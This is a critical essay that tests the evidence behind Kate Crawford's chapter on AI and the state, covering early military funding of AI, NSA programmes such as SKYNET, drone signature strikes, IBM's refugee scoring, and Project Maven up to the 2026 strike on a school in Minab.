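# Kate Crawford's Atlas of AI on the state, military AI and surveillance

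## The book and what its chapter on the state argues

Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) is a book about what it takes to make artificial intelligence and who gains from it. Crawford studies the politics of technology, and had worked in both universities and a corporate research laboratory for almost a decade when she wrote it. Federico Cugurullo, reviewing the book in the journal *Tecnoscienza*, describes her as a researcher at Microsoft Research and chair of AI and Justice at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. She writes about the AI industry more than algorithms. She uses "AI" to mean the whole industry, including its politics, labour, culture and capital, and "machine learning" to mean the technical methods.

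Each of the six main chapters covers one ingredient of AI. Earth begins in the lithium mines of Nevada, and Labor covers Amazon's warehouses and the pieceworkers who label data for pennies. Data is about the collection of photographs and text to train models, Classification is about the labels that engineers put on people, and Affect is about software that supposedly reads emotions from faces. State, on pages 181 to 209, deals with armies, spies, police and welfare offices. A concluding chapter, Power, connects these subjects. Crawford's thesis, stated on page 8, is that building AI at scale takes so much capital that the systems end up serving whoever is already dominant. This makes AI a "registry of power", meaning a record of who holds it.

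Crawford applies the same thesis to superintelligence, the idea that a machine intelligence could emerge and dominate or destroy humanity. On page 214 she calls the utopian and dystopian stories about AI "metaphysical twins". Enthusiasts treat AI as the solution to every problem and pessimists treat it as the greatest peril, but she argues that both attribute power to the technology itself and forget the companies, agencies and budgets behind it. This draws attention away from austerity, racial inequality and exploited labour, and from the people whom AI systems already dominate. Her argument concerns what people pay attention to and gives no reason to think a dangerous machine intelligence is impossible, so someone could accept everything she writes about surveillance and still worry about one. She comes closest to a technical argument when she remarks that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing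 program, is statistical analysis at scale and not magic. That explains how the program came to play well but leaves open what later systems can do.

### Four claims about AI and the state

In the State chapter, Crawford discusses the files that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), then the Pentagon's contract with Google to analyse drone video, and then companies such as Palantir that sell data analysis to police. She makes four claims throughout the chapter, though she does not number them, and they need different kinds of evidence.

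Crawford makes the historical claim that military and intelligence agencies paid for AI research from the 1950s and steered it. She writes that the field has always been "strongly guided by military support and often military priorities" (p. 184). Grant files and budgets can establish who paid. Steering is harder to establish, since a sponsor may fund research without choosing its topics. Evidence for it would include projects that researchers took up, dropped or changed because a sponsor asked.

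Crawford then moves from money to ideas. On page 185 she writes that battlefield notions such as target, asset and anomaly detection, along with subtler grades of high, medium and low risk, became part of the "overall logics" of AI, and on page 207 she describes welfare software as "designed on a threat-targeting model". Most of the chapter's argument depends on this claim that civilian systems inherited military ideas. Supporting it requires tracing a category from a military system to a civilian one through particular people, code or contracts. Resemblance alone is not enough, and the claim is weaker wherever the civilian category came from an earlier civilian one.

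Crawford argues that technologies that were once available only to intelligence agencies, and were "extralegal by design", have passed through contractors to police, immigration and welfare offices. This claim is more about tools than ideas and is easier to check. Procurement records could show whether a company sold much the same product to an army and then to a city. Her claim would be weaker if the city bought a different kind of product, or if its police already worked the same way before the contractor arrived.

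Crawford also argues that states depend on their suppliers. She writes on page 208 that they are making deals with "technology companies they can't control or even fully understand", while the companies take on public functions for which they are ill suited. Cugurullo restates this as states no longer controlling AI at all, which is stronger than anything Crawford writes; she calls the arrangement an uncomfortable bargain. Her claim would be supported if a government tried to overrule or replace a supplier and failed, but not if it succeeded without much trouble.

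### Who paid for early AI

Crawford's evidence for the funding claim takes up about one of the chapter's twenty-nine pages and comes from a single book, *The Closed World* (1996), the historian Paul Edwards's study of computing in Cold War America. She takes from Edwards the statement that the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), a research-funding arm of the Pentagon, was the primary patron of AI for the field's first twenty years, and a boast by Robert Sproull, a former director of the agency, that a whole generation of computer experts got their start on its money. She also writes that the Office of Naval Research partly funded the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. Her endnote for that sentence reads only "Edwards", with no page number.

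The Dartmouth detail is probably wrong. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month study by ten men to the Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, which draws on the foundation's file, lists the topics as programs for automatic computers, the use of language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improving machines, abstraction, the complexity of calculations, randomness and creativity. None of them is military. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, John McCarthy, the mathematician who had the idea, asked for $13,500 and got $7,500 from Robert Morison, a foundation officer who thought it "a modest gamble". McCarthy's *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), written from memory, gives the same figure for the grant but puts the request at $15,000.

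Neither McCarthy nor the Archive Center mentions a naval grant. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), philanthropy and industry paid for the workshop and the government did not. The book is about what public money had done for computing, so the Council had little reason to leave the Navy out.

Some military money was still involved. RAND, the think tank that the US Air Force set up after the Second World War, supported its own people's attendance. By McCarthy's account, only two parties came to Dartmouth with results from working programs. One was Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers. The other was the team of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the RAND programmer Clifford Shaw, whose Logic Theorist proved theorems in symbolic logic. The Air Force had paid for nearly all of the team's work on it through RAND. McCarthy also took the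 idea of a summer study partly from one that RAND had run on a defence topic. Crawford seems to have the wrong sponsor for the workshop, but it is roughly right that the armed forces were close to AI's beginnings.

The record supports Crawford better after 1956. IBM had supported some of the first AI work, but an internal report from about 1960 opposed broad support for the field. ARPA opened its computing office in 1962 and, according to the National Research Council, turned a few small projects into a large and prestigious field. The agency provided most of the American support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. Thomas Haigh, in the Communications of the ACM column *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, repeats a report that ARPA spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined.

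Crawford's claim that US intelligence agencies, alongside DARPA, have been major drivers of AI research since the 1950s lacks this support for the intelligence agencies. All the evidence she gives is about military research agencies. Haigh's column mentions the CIA once, as a co-sponsor of the panel whose damning 1966 report caused American funding for machine translation to dry up.

J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of ARPA's computing office, justified AI as a key to better command and control, the systems through which commanders follow and direct their forces. Crawford lists command and control among the military priorities that shaped the field. Yet the National Research Council found that for the first ten to fifteen years, researchers such as McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could regard their work as "essentially unfettered by immediate applications". Project MAC, a large computing project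 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. ARPA held no formal competition for such money and asked for no particular deliverables.

That changed in 1973, when Congress barred the agency from funding work without a direct bearing on military needs. Legislators acted out of a Vietnam-era fear that the military had too much power over universities, but the ban also tied the agency's remaining research money more tightly to military purposes. The agency therefore steered research least in the founding years, the period for which Crawford's argument most depends on such steering.

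Haigh is inclined to see the founders as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted some Cold War money to their own obsessions. He quotes Philip Agre, who trained in AI at MIT and later became a critic of the field, as saying that if AI was a servant of the military, "it enjoyed a wildly indulgent master". Other historians disagree. Yarden Katz, whom Haigh also cites, regards the technical shifts in AI's history as distractions from its steady service to militarism, American imperialism and capitalism. Haigh's case relies on what researchers thought of their own freedom. Minsky reportedly held that Pentagon money corrupted the intellect less than Commerce Department money would have, but a well-funded grantee could be expected to think so. A patron can also influence research by choosing whom to fund. ARPA concentrated its money on a handful of laboratories, and their interests defined the field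 for a long time.

But this kind of selection is also a problem for Crawford's argument. The favoured laboratories mostly pursued symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules, whereas the systems in her chapter mostly learn patterns from masses of data. These learning systems have mixed origins. Frank Rosenblatt built his perceptrons, the most important of the early neural networks, in a university laboratory with Navy money, which supports her argument. Speech recognition owes much to statisticians, electrical engineers and information theorists, and the National Research Council notes that these researchers often did not consider themselves AI researchers. Industry and government both funded the work. Crawford credits DARPA money with computer vision, automatic translation and autonomous vehicles. She does not trace who paid for the machine learning that companies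 were selling by the 2010s, and on page 188 she reports that the Pentagon by then had to court those companies because it lacked their expertise and infrastructure.

### Whether the origin matters

Even if the funding claim were true in every detail, it would not follow that AI is military in character today, because the origin of a technology does not fix its use. Military agencies supplied about 80 per cent of federal research and development money in the 1950s, by Haigh's figure. The US Army commissioned ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, and IBM's first commercial model was known informally as the "Defense Calculator". ARPA also backed computer graphics and the research that led to the internet. If military sponsorship made a technology permanently military, nearly all of computing would be military, and the argument would not distinguish AI from the rest. LISP, the programming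 language that McCarthy devised for AI research, influenced the design of Java through its automatic handling of memory, but that does not make a Java program that prints bus timetables a tool of command and control.

Crawford does not address this objection by name, but her answer is clear enough from page 185. In her view, a way of sorting the world lasted, and the money matters because it brought that way of sorting with it. The reply is fair, but it makes her argument depend entirely on the inheritance claim.

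One of her own cases shows how heavy the burden of proof is. Michigan ran a system called MiDAS that treated almost any discrepancy in an unemployment claim as possible fraud. It wrongly flagged more than 40,000 residents, and the state seized tax refunds, garnished wages and imposed penalties of four times the sums in question. Crawford sees the same logic in MiDAS as in the targeting of terrorists. The harm is clear, but she doesn't show that the system came from military or intelligence work. She names no military contractor, borrowed code or official who came over from intelligence. The motive she alleges is domestic. On page 206 she writes that the governor, Rick Snyder, set out to make the state's poorest people less secure and used budget cuts as cover. Whether Snyder wanted that or only wanted savings, an auditor's ordinary search for irregular entries could have led to the same software.

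On page 205, Crawford describes borrowing in the other direction, with the security side of the state using lenders' models of creditworthiness in systems that decide who may cross a border. A history of AI could also start in management. Newell and Simon did much of their early work at a business school, the Graduate School of Industrial Administration at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and Newell later stressed that their research followed the school's larger agenda of studying decisions and problem solving. Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would soon be able to take over any human function in an organisation. The National Research Council records that the Air Force and the Navy paid for most of this research until the early 1960s, which shows that knowing who funded research may tell us little about where its ideas came from.

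Crawford has another reply that doesn't depend on history. On page 223 she argues that the infrastructure behind AI pushes towards centralised control, whoever built it first. She says trying to democratise it would be a little like democratising weapons manufacture in the service of peace, and borrows the poet Audre Lorde's line that the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house. That argument is about present ownership, so its strength would be the same if the Rockefeller Foundation had paid for everything.

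The chapter has little on the years that matter most for its inheritance claim, when military categories would have had to pass into commercial software. Crawford leaves Edwards's story in the mid-1980s and, apart from a short passage on earlier Pentagon strategies, resumes with the NSA's internal slides. Her case for the inheritance therefore rests on the leaked documents and the contracts of the 2010s. A reviewer for HASTAC, in *Kate Crawford’s “Atlas of AI”*, observed that her account of the ties between AI and the military "largely focuses on events of the 2010s". The reviewer also wanted more on the longer history of racial surveillance, which the scholar Simone Browne connects with colonial expansion and the Atlantic slave trade. If Browne is right, some of the sorting that Crawford traces to the Cold War is centuries older.

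## The Snowden archive and killing on the strength of metadata

The State chapter opens with Crawford at a laptop on the tenth floor of a New York warehouse. The laptop is air-gapped (not connected to any network) and holds the files that Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013. Laura Poitras, a filmmaker who had reported on the leak, first gave Crawford access in 2014. Crawford writes that the archive contains "some of the most specific details" of how intelligence agencies began to use machine learning (p. 181). If so, it is the obvious place to look for the military categories that she says later passed into civilian software.

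Crawford had already written about reading the Snowden archive in *Asking the Oracle*, where she likens it to the oracle at Delphi because each question brought cryptic answers and then more questions. She could read the documents only in that building and could not copy them. The software had a search box but no easy way to browse, so what she found depended on the search terms she thought of. The archive also has gaps, she writes, because it ends on the day Snowden made his copies, the NSA keeps its departments' work apart, and many links in the copied web pages were dead. Reporters relied mostly on PowerPoint presentations, which NSA staff had made to impress generals, other analysts and the politicians who fund the agency.

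In the essay she asks whether anyone should believe one of these presentations, which "reads a lot like a sales pitch". She answers that even exaggerated slides show what the agency wanted to do. That is fair, but it makes the slides better evidence of the agency's ambitions than of its capabilities. In the book she compares the documents with AI marketing brochures but leaves out the warning that the slides may exaggerate.

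Crawford also changed the label for the techniques whose growth the archive records. In the essay, they are techniques "that we now call 'big data'". In a very similar passage about the same documents on page 182 of the book, they are techniques "we now refer to as artificial intelligence". An agency can collect and search enormous amounts of data without machine learning, so Crawford needs examples of programs that learned from the data to justify the new label.

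### TREASUREMAP and FOXACID

Crawford describes two programmes from the Snowden archive, TREASUREMAP and FOXACID. TREASUREMAP was meant to map the internet in close to real time, with the location and owner of every connected computer, phone and router. One slide shows the map as a stack of layers, with geography near the bottom, then the network, then a "cyber persona layer" illustrated with old iMacs and Nokia phones, and finally a "persona layer" of people, drawn as clip-art figures joined by lines. FOXACID targeted chosen individuals. Analysts lured a target to a website or into clicking on a tailored email, and the NSA then planted software that stayed on the computer and reported what its owner did.

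As Crawford describes them, TREASUREMAP is a very large database with a visual display, and FOXACID is a way of getting spyware onto a computer. Either may have used machine learning, but she doesn't indicate that either did.

Crawford connects the Snowden documents to the present by comparing them with commercial products. She finds TREASUREMAP's layered diagram remarkably like the work of Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used Facebook data to profile voters. Both treated people as points in a web of relations. But Cambridge Analytica sold persuasion, and her account of TREASUREMAP describes no attempt to change people's minds.

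Crawford also suggests that TREASUREMAP was a precursor to Facebook's view of its own network. But Facebook was already recording the friendships of hundreds of millions of people when Snowden copied the files, and its users had supplied those connections themselves. If there was any borrowing, the NSA's slide designer may have copied the look of the diagram from social networks.

Crawford likens FOXACID to Amazon Ring, the doorbell camera, because both record everyday activity. Police can ask Ring owners for footage without a warrant, so Ring recordings can also reach the state. But Ring owners buy the camera and can refuse the request, whereas FOXACID depended on its targets not knowing about it. The neighbours and passers-by whom Ring films are closer to FOXACID's targets, since they did not agree to be recorded. None of these comparisons involves an engineer, a contract or code that moved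 from the NSA to a company, so they illustrate the inheritance claim but give it little support.

### SKYNET

Crawford's chapter omits a better example from the Snowden archive. The Intercept (2015) published slides about SKYNET, an NSA programme that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda's couriers.

NSA analysts open their June 2012 presentation, *SKYNET Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, by asking whether they could use a handful of couriers' phones to find others that behave similarly. They had seven known couriers and metadata on about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan, such as where each phone travelled and how its owner used it.

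The analysts' first method averaged the couriers' behaviour into one profile and ranked other phones by how close they came to it. It could find half of the couriers only by wrongly flagging at least 20 per cent of everyone else. The analysts then trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a series of tests on the data. To test it, they withheld one courier at a time, trained the model to distinguish the other six from ordinary Pakistanis, and checked whether it could find the missing one. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of ordinary phones. The analysts then added more training examples, choosing phones that appeared in the agency's own reports with the word "courier" and had interesting travel patterns. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

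This is machine learning in the strict sense, since the model learned the pattern of a courier's phone use from examples. It supports Crawford's statement that the archive documents early machine learning in intelligence. It gives weaker support to her statement that the agencies helped to develop the techniques, because the random forest was a standard published method by 2012. A second set of NSA slides, published by The Intercept as *SKYNET* (2015), lists MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard as partners. This is evidence of a tie between the agency and universities, but it doesn't show which way the ideas travelled.

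In a population of 55 million, an error rate of 0.18 per cent amounts to 99,000 people, and 0.008 per cent to 4,400. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* reports the objection of George Danezis, a security professor at University College London, that the 0.18 per cent rate would class thousands of innocent Pakistanis as terrorists. Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, warned that results are "ridiculously optimistic" when analysts test a model on the records that trained it. That criticism does not seem to apply to the couriers, because the analysts held each one out in turn. Ball also objected, in Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, that there are very few known terrorists to train and test on, which is harder to answer. With seven couriers, finding one more or one fewer changes the miss rate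 by 14 percentage points.

The totals of 99,000 and 4,400 assume that the NSA would treat every phone above the threshold as a suspect, but the analysts seem to have been more interested in the highest-scoring phones. Of the top 500, 21 were already under surveillance, which the analysts took as a hopeful sign, though they called the results preliminary. This overlap mostly measures agreement with what the agency already suspected, and some of the training examples came from the agency's own reports. In the second set of slides, the courier models appear alongside many simpler filters, such as those for phones that only receive calls or that change SIM cards too often, and a "human in the loop" evaluates the travel reports.

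The highest-scoring phone travelling between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. Zaidan "absolutely" denied to The Intercept that he belonged to al-Qaeda. The Committee to Protect Journalists said the NSA's information appeared to reflect a journalist's normal contact with sources (CPJ 2015). Zaidan was already under suspicion and had a watch-list number, but an analyst could easily have read the model's score as confirmation. The score was accurate in the sense that his calls and journeys did resemble a courier's, and he had received several of bin Laden's taped messages. But the metadata could not show whether he was working for al-Qaeda or reporting on it.

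### From a flag to a strike

Crawford discusses drone strikes on page 203. In a personality strike, the United States attacks a person it has identified. In a signature strike, it attacks an unidentified person because that person's behaviour looks like a terrorist's. Towards the end of George W. Bush's second term, the CIA argued for the power to carry out signature strikes. Barack Obama later signed a secret order letting them continue in Pakistan, according to a briefing by the legal charity Reprieve.

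Crawford defines a signature strike as a killing based on a person's "metadata signature", and quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA: "We kill people based on metadata." Her example, however, is the NSA locating a suspect's SIM card so that the military can kill whoever is holding the phone. Here the government uses metadata to find someone it already suspects. It may kill the wrong man if the suspect has lent out his phone, but that is a different mistake from targeting a stranger because of how he travels. Hayden's remark could cover both practices.

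She is right that a signature strike depends on correlation. Once a pattern passes some threshold, she writes, suspicion is enough for action without definitive proof. The trouble with this is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that a country has 50 million people and 1,000 of them are real targets. A test finds half of the targets and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 500 targets and about 50,000 other people, so the share of flags that are right is

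500 / (500 + 50,000) ≈ 1 per cent.

The test is still informative. A random person has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being a target, while a flagged person has a chance of about 1 in 100. That might justify a closer look, but someone who fired on every flag would be wrong about 99 times in 100. SKYNET's lower false-alarm rate of 0.008 per cent would produce 4,000 false flags, and about 11 per cent of all flags would be right. For half of them to be right, the test could wrongly flag no more than one person in 100,000. Further checks help if they do not repeat the same error. More metadata on Zaidan would have been of little use, because his job made his travel, calls and contacts all look suspicious.

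There is no public evidence that the United States killed anyone on a SKYNET score alone. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used the results. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that SKYNET chose targets by itself and much more likely that metadata analysis was one of several sources for human decisions. Another reason for doubt is that a courier can be worth more alive, since he may lead to the people he serves, as one led the CIA to bin Laden. *Killer algorithms*, an opinion piece in The Jordan Times, asserts that AI raises the red flags behind signature strikes in Yemen. It infers this from the American admission that drones attack unidentified people and from the shortage of human sources there. But an analyst watching drone video can also find someone's behaviour suspicious without a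 model.

Better statistics would not settle whether someone is a lawful target. As Just Security explains, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires armies to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. In its manual at the time, the Pentagon rejected any such legal presumption and asked commanders to decide in good faith on the information they had. Belonging to a suspect network is also not enough to make someone a lawful target, since much depends on what the person does, so the legal question could remain open even if a model correctly identified a man as knowing militants.

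### What Reprieve counted

To show how imprecise signature strikes are, Crawford cites an estimate that drone strikes aimed at 41 people killed 1,147. But the estimate comes from Reprieve's *You Never Die Twice* (2014), which is about named men on the US government's Kill List, so the estimate is evidence about personality strikes.

Reprieve's researchers used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's records of strikes in Pakistan and Yemen between November 2002 and August 2014. They looked for men whom the press had reported as targeted or killed more than once, and accepted a single media report to link a man to a strike. They then added up the deaths, counting each strike once even if it had several supposed targets, and got 874 people in Pakistan and 273 in Yemen. Reprieve presents the total as a maximum ("as many as 1,147"), but Crawford presents it as an estimate.

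The method leaves out every target whom the first strike killed, so the average of 28 other deaths per target is weak evidence about personality strikes in general. Some of the other dead may also have been militants. Officials, usually anonymous, supplied three-quarters of the reports linking a man to a strike. An official could have attached a well-known name to an embarrassing strike afterwards, so the total may include some signature strikes. Nobody could identify those strikes from the published data.

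Crawford quotes Jennifer Gibson, who led the work on the report, as saying that drones are only as precise as the intelligence behind them. The report does support this more general point. In two attempts to kill Ayman al-Zawahiri, the CIA killed 76 children and 29 adults and missed him. Reprieve also found a man with the same name as someone on the Kill List. The United States targeted him at least three times and eventually killed him, and only later killed the man it wanted. So the government could get a person's identity badly wrong even without relying on a behavioural signature.

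### IBM's score for refugees

Crawford next follows the idea of the signature from drone strikes to asylum. In 2015, while Syrians were fleeing to Europe, IBM tested its i2 Enterprise Insight Analysis software as a way to tell refugees from terrorists, producing an experimental "terrorist credit score". Defense One's *Refugee or Terrorist?* (2016), her source for the case, reports that IBM had bought the software in 2011 and added features from Watson, its quiz-playing AI.

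Crawford writes that the analysts used Twitter posts, an official list of people who had drowned off Greece and Turkey, and an invented data set modelled on what border guards would have. Defense One instead describes the dead as casualties of the conflict whose names came from press reports. The refugees whom IBM scored were fictional. Privacy International's *IBM claims its i2 software can identify terrorists* describes a hypothetical scenario with an invented list of passport holders and a score meant to prompt further checks. Crawford mentions the invented data but also writes that Syrian refugees did not know that IBM was harvesting their personal data for the trial. The inputs may have included real people's posts, but IBM did not score real asylum seekers. The trial also could not show how often the score would be wrong in practice, because whoever invented the refugees also decided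 which of them were terrorists.

IBM's score was still hypothetical when Levinson-Waldman (2016) wrote about it that February in *IBM's Terrorist-Hunting Software Raises Troubling Questions*, and there seems to be no public record of a government using it on refugees. But IBM attended a session in 2017 about software for the "extreme vetting" of immigrants. *Corporate Watchdog Seeks IBM Withdrawal From 'Extreme Vetting' Work* (2017), in 24/7 Wall St., reported that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, wanted to predict whether an applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society" or intended to commit crimes or terrorist acts. IBM responded, according to WRAL TechWire, that it was too early to say whether it would bid and that it would not take on work against its values.

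Air travel offers a better example of a system that a government ordered. The Intercept (2018) reported that the US Department of Homeland Security had hired DataRobot, a machine-learning company, to build models that would identify high-risk passengers in less than a second. The department planned to give the software to foreign airports for free. Its contract required the algorithm to become more accurate as it encountered false positives. Since nearly all passengers are innocent, most flags would probably be wrong here too. Crawford would expect a civilian department to sort travellers by threat in this way, but The Intercept does not trace the method to a military system.

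The history of IBM's software also gives the inheritance claim little support. When IBM unveiled the product in late 2014, it promoted it as a way to find criminal threats in corporate data, and the idea of a credit score comes from lending. The best evidence for the claim in this case is a remark by Andrew Borene, an IBM executive, whom Crawford quotes on page 204. Borene said that colleagues in Europe were hearing concerns about "fighting-age males" who came off the boats looking "awfully healthy". That category comes from war, and the national security blog emptywheel uses nearly the same phrase, "military aged males", for the unidentified men whom American drones kill. Borene used it to explain why a company might score asylum seekers, which is the kind of link between war and civilian software that Crawford needs. But his remark is one executive's explanation of a demonstration on invented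 people, and her claim is about how AI in general came to sort the rest of us.

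## Project Maven, from Google's contract to the war on Iran

The NSA could build SKYNET with its own analysts, but the armed forces had fewer people who could do such work. Crawford next describes how the Pentagon went to Silicon Valley for that expertise.

Crawford begins with a strategy called the Third Offset. The Pentagon uses "offset" to mean a technological advantage that makes up for a weakness the country cannot fix directly. Nuclear weapons made up for the size of the Soviet army in the 1950s, and precision-guided bombs and stealth aircraft did the same after the Soviet Union caught up in nuclear weapons. By 2014 China and Russia had precision weapons of their own. Crawford credits the Third Offset to Ash Carter, defence secretary from 2015 to 2017, and describes it as combining AI, computational warfare and robots. But Kevin Baker's *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay on the history of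 military targeting, dates the announcement to 2014, when Chuck Hagel was secretary and Robert Work was his deputy. Work insisted that the strategy was less about any particular technology than about making decisions faster than China and Russia. Crawford says little about speed, which became the main selling point of the system that followed.

### Google's contract and who came after

Robert Work signed the memo that created Project Maven in April 2017. Drones were recording far more video than anyone could watch, and the Pentagon wanted software that would let an analyst choose a person or vehicle and see every other clip in which that person or vehicle appeared. Crawford notes that the Pentagon was willing to send algorithms to the battlefield when they were only 80 per cent complete (p. 189).

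The early results were worse than that figure suggests. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a history of Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, had paid a start-up $120,000 for a demonstration in which a white dot appeared whenever the software detected a certain object. By the end of 2017 the team had algorithms running in Somalia, where special forces found them useless and disconnected them. The operators later found some use for the software, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

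Google joined Project Maven late in 2017 through a staffing company, according to Suchman's *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*. Crawford writes that Fei-Fei Li, then a chief scientist at Google, was adamant about keeping the project secret. But in the leaked email that Crawford quotes, Li advises colleagues on how to describe the contract, which is not quite a demand for secrecy. She tells them to avoid "any mention or implication of AI" because the subject would be "red meat to the media". The press reported Google's role in March 2018, and more than 3,100 employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war. On 1 June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and six days later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

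Google also withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a ten-billion-dollar contract to move the Pentagon's computing to the cloud. Crawford's account ends with Microsoft beating Amazon to the contract. The Pentagon cancelled it in July 2021, after a long legal challenge from Amazon. The following year it divided a successor contract among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and it had very few alternatives if it dropped one of them.

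The protest changed Google's policy more than it changed Maven, which spread to more than 60 sites in 2018. Google's algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. In 2025 Google dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance.

In an endnote, Crawford says that Anduril Industries, a defence start-up founded by Palmer Luckey, later picked up Maven. Her source, The Intercept's *Defense Tech Startup Founded by Trump’s Most Prominent Silicon Valley Supporters* (2019), reports only that Anduril was one of several companies with Maven contracts. Anduril started in 2018, before Google had left, and worked on virtual-reality displays that would show soldiers the battlefield and possible targets. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon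 project in 2018* reports that Microsoft and Amazon also stepped in.

Palantir began working with Cukor in 2018 on a single platform for displaying video, other data and Maven's detections. The prototype became the Maven Smart System. Palantir ended up as the main contractor, as later accounts of it taking over from Google say, but its platform was a different product from the image recognition that Google had supplied. Poulson (2023), in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, reported that the Pentagon had published a notice justifying its purchase of the software without competition.

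### Killing people "incorrectly"

Crawford's main point about Maven is that the argument over it shifted from ethics to accuracy. The employees who protested had asked whether Google should help with war at all. On page 191 she quotes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who described a general concern in the industry about the military using its products "to kill people incorrectly". In her reading, Schmidt was responding strategically to the protest by replacing the employees' question with one about accuracy, which engineers can promise to improve.

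Schmidt cannot have been responding to the protest. CNAS's transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), dates the remark to 13 November 2017, four months before the press reported Google's contract. Someone in the audience had asked how technology companies should deal with the military, and whether the terms on which Google bought DeepMind restricted such work. Schmidt traced the industry's concern to the Vietnam War. He was then executive chairman of Google's parent company and chaired a board that advised the Pentagon. He praised Maven in the same talk without mentioning Google's part in it. The remark shows that an influential man already thought the objection was about mistakes, but it did not divert the employees, who made their demand later.

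Crawford's broader observation is better supported, because people who worked on Maven did argue this way. During the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven was not involved, and one member of its team blamed Google's resistance, writing that the ten would have lived if the military had got AI onto its drone feeds sooner. As late as November 2026, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described a company focusing on civilian protection.

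Lucy Suchman, who studies technology at Lancaster University, explains that accuracy is an incomplete answer because making missiles better at hitting their designated targets does not make those targets legitimate. She cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of 3,341 people killed by drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. Of these, 52 were known high-value targets, 724 were children or other civilians, and the remaining 2,565 were listed only as "other". Nobody can say how accurate the strikes that killed this last group were without knowing who the dead were.

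Maven also raises the question of how its training images were labelled. People marked up 150,000 images by hand, in 38 categories, to train the first models, and Suchman asks what the categories were and what makes a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck". If the label is only "truck", an analyst still has to decide whose truck it is, but if the label is "militant", whoever wrote the training instructions has already partly decided who counts as one. The Pentagon has kept the categories secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the analysts' judgement the software replaced.

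Suchman also offers evidence against Crawford's inheritance claim. She writes that the companies selling "pattern of life" analysis to the military were inspired by predictive analytics in finance, marketing and consumer research, so in this case the methods moved from business to the military.

### What the Maven Smart System does

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by CSIS, a Washington think tank that reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, describes how the system can be used to carry out a strike. The software combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. A user selects a target and gets a ranked list of the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, compared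 by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Staff previously had to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

In exercises, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before.

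Anthropic's language model, Claude, was part of the system, but accounts of its role conflict. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Baker denies that Claude or any other language model detects targets or matches weapons to them. He says Palantir added language models in late 2024 to summarise documents and answer questions. CSIS gives language models a somewhat larger role. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that the models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action, and an unnamed official said they had made targeting five times faster. Baker is probably right that other software finds the targets, but he seems too quick to conclude that the language model never mattered.

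### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths.

The building stood next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Iranians had walled it off and turned it into a school years earlier, but an American military database, which nobody had updated since at least 2013, still listed it as a military facility. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school had its own website. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American coverage, adds that satellite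 images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

The missiles seem to have hit the building the planners chose, so this is the kind of error that Suchman says precision cannot fix. But it was simpler than the cases that worry her most. A recent photograph or the analyst's note would have been enough to show that the building was a school, without any theory of what counts as a threat, and software could have helped people check either one.

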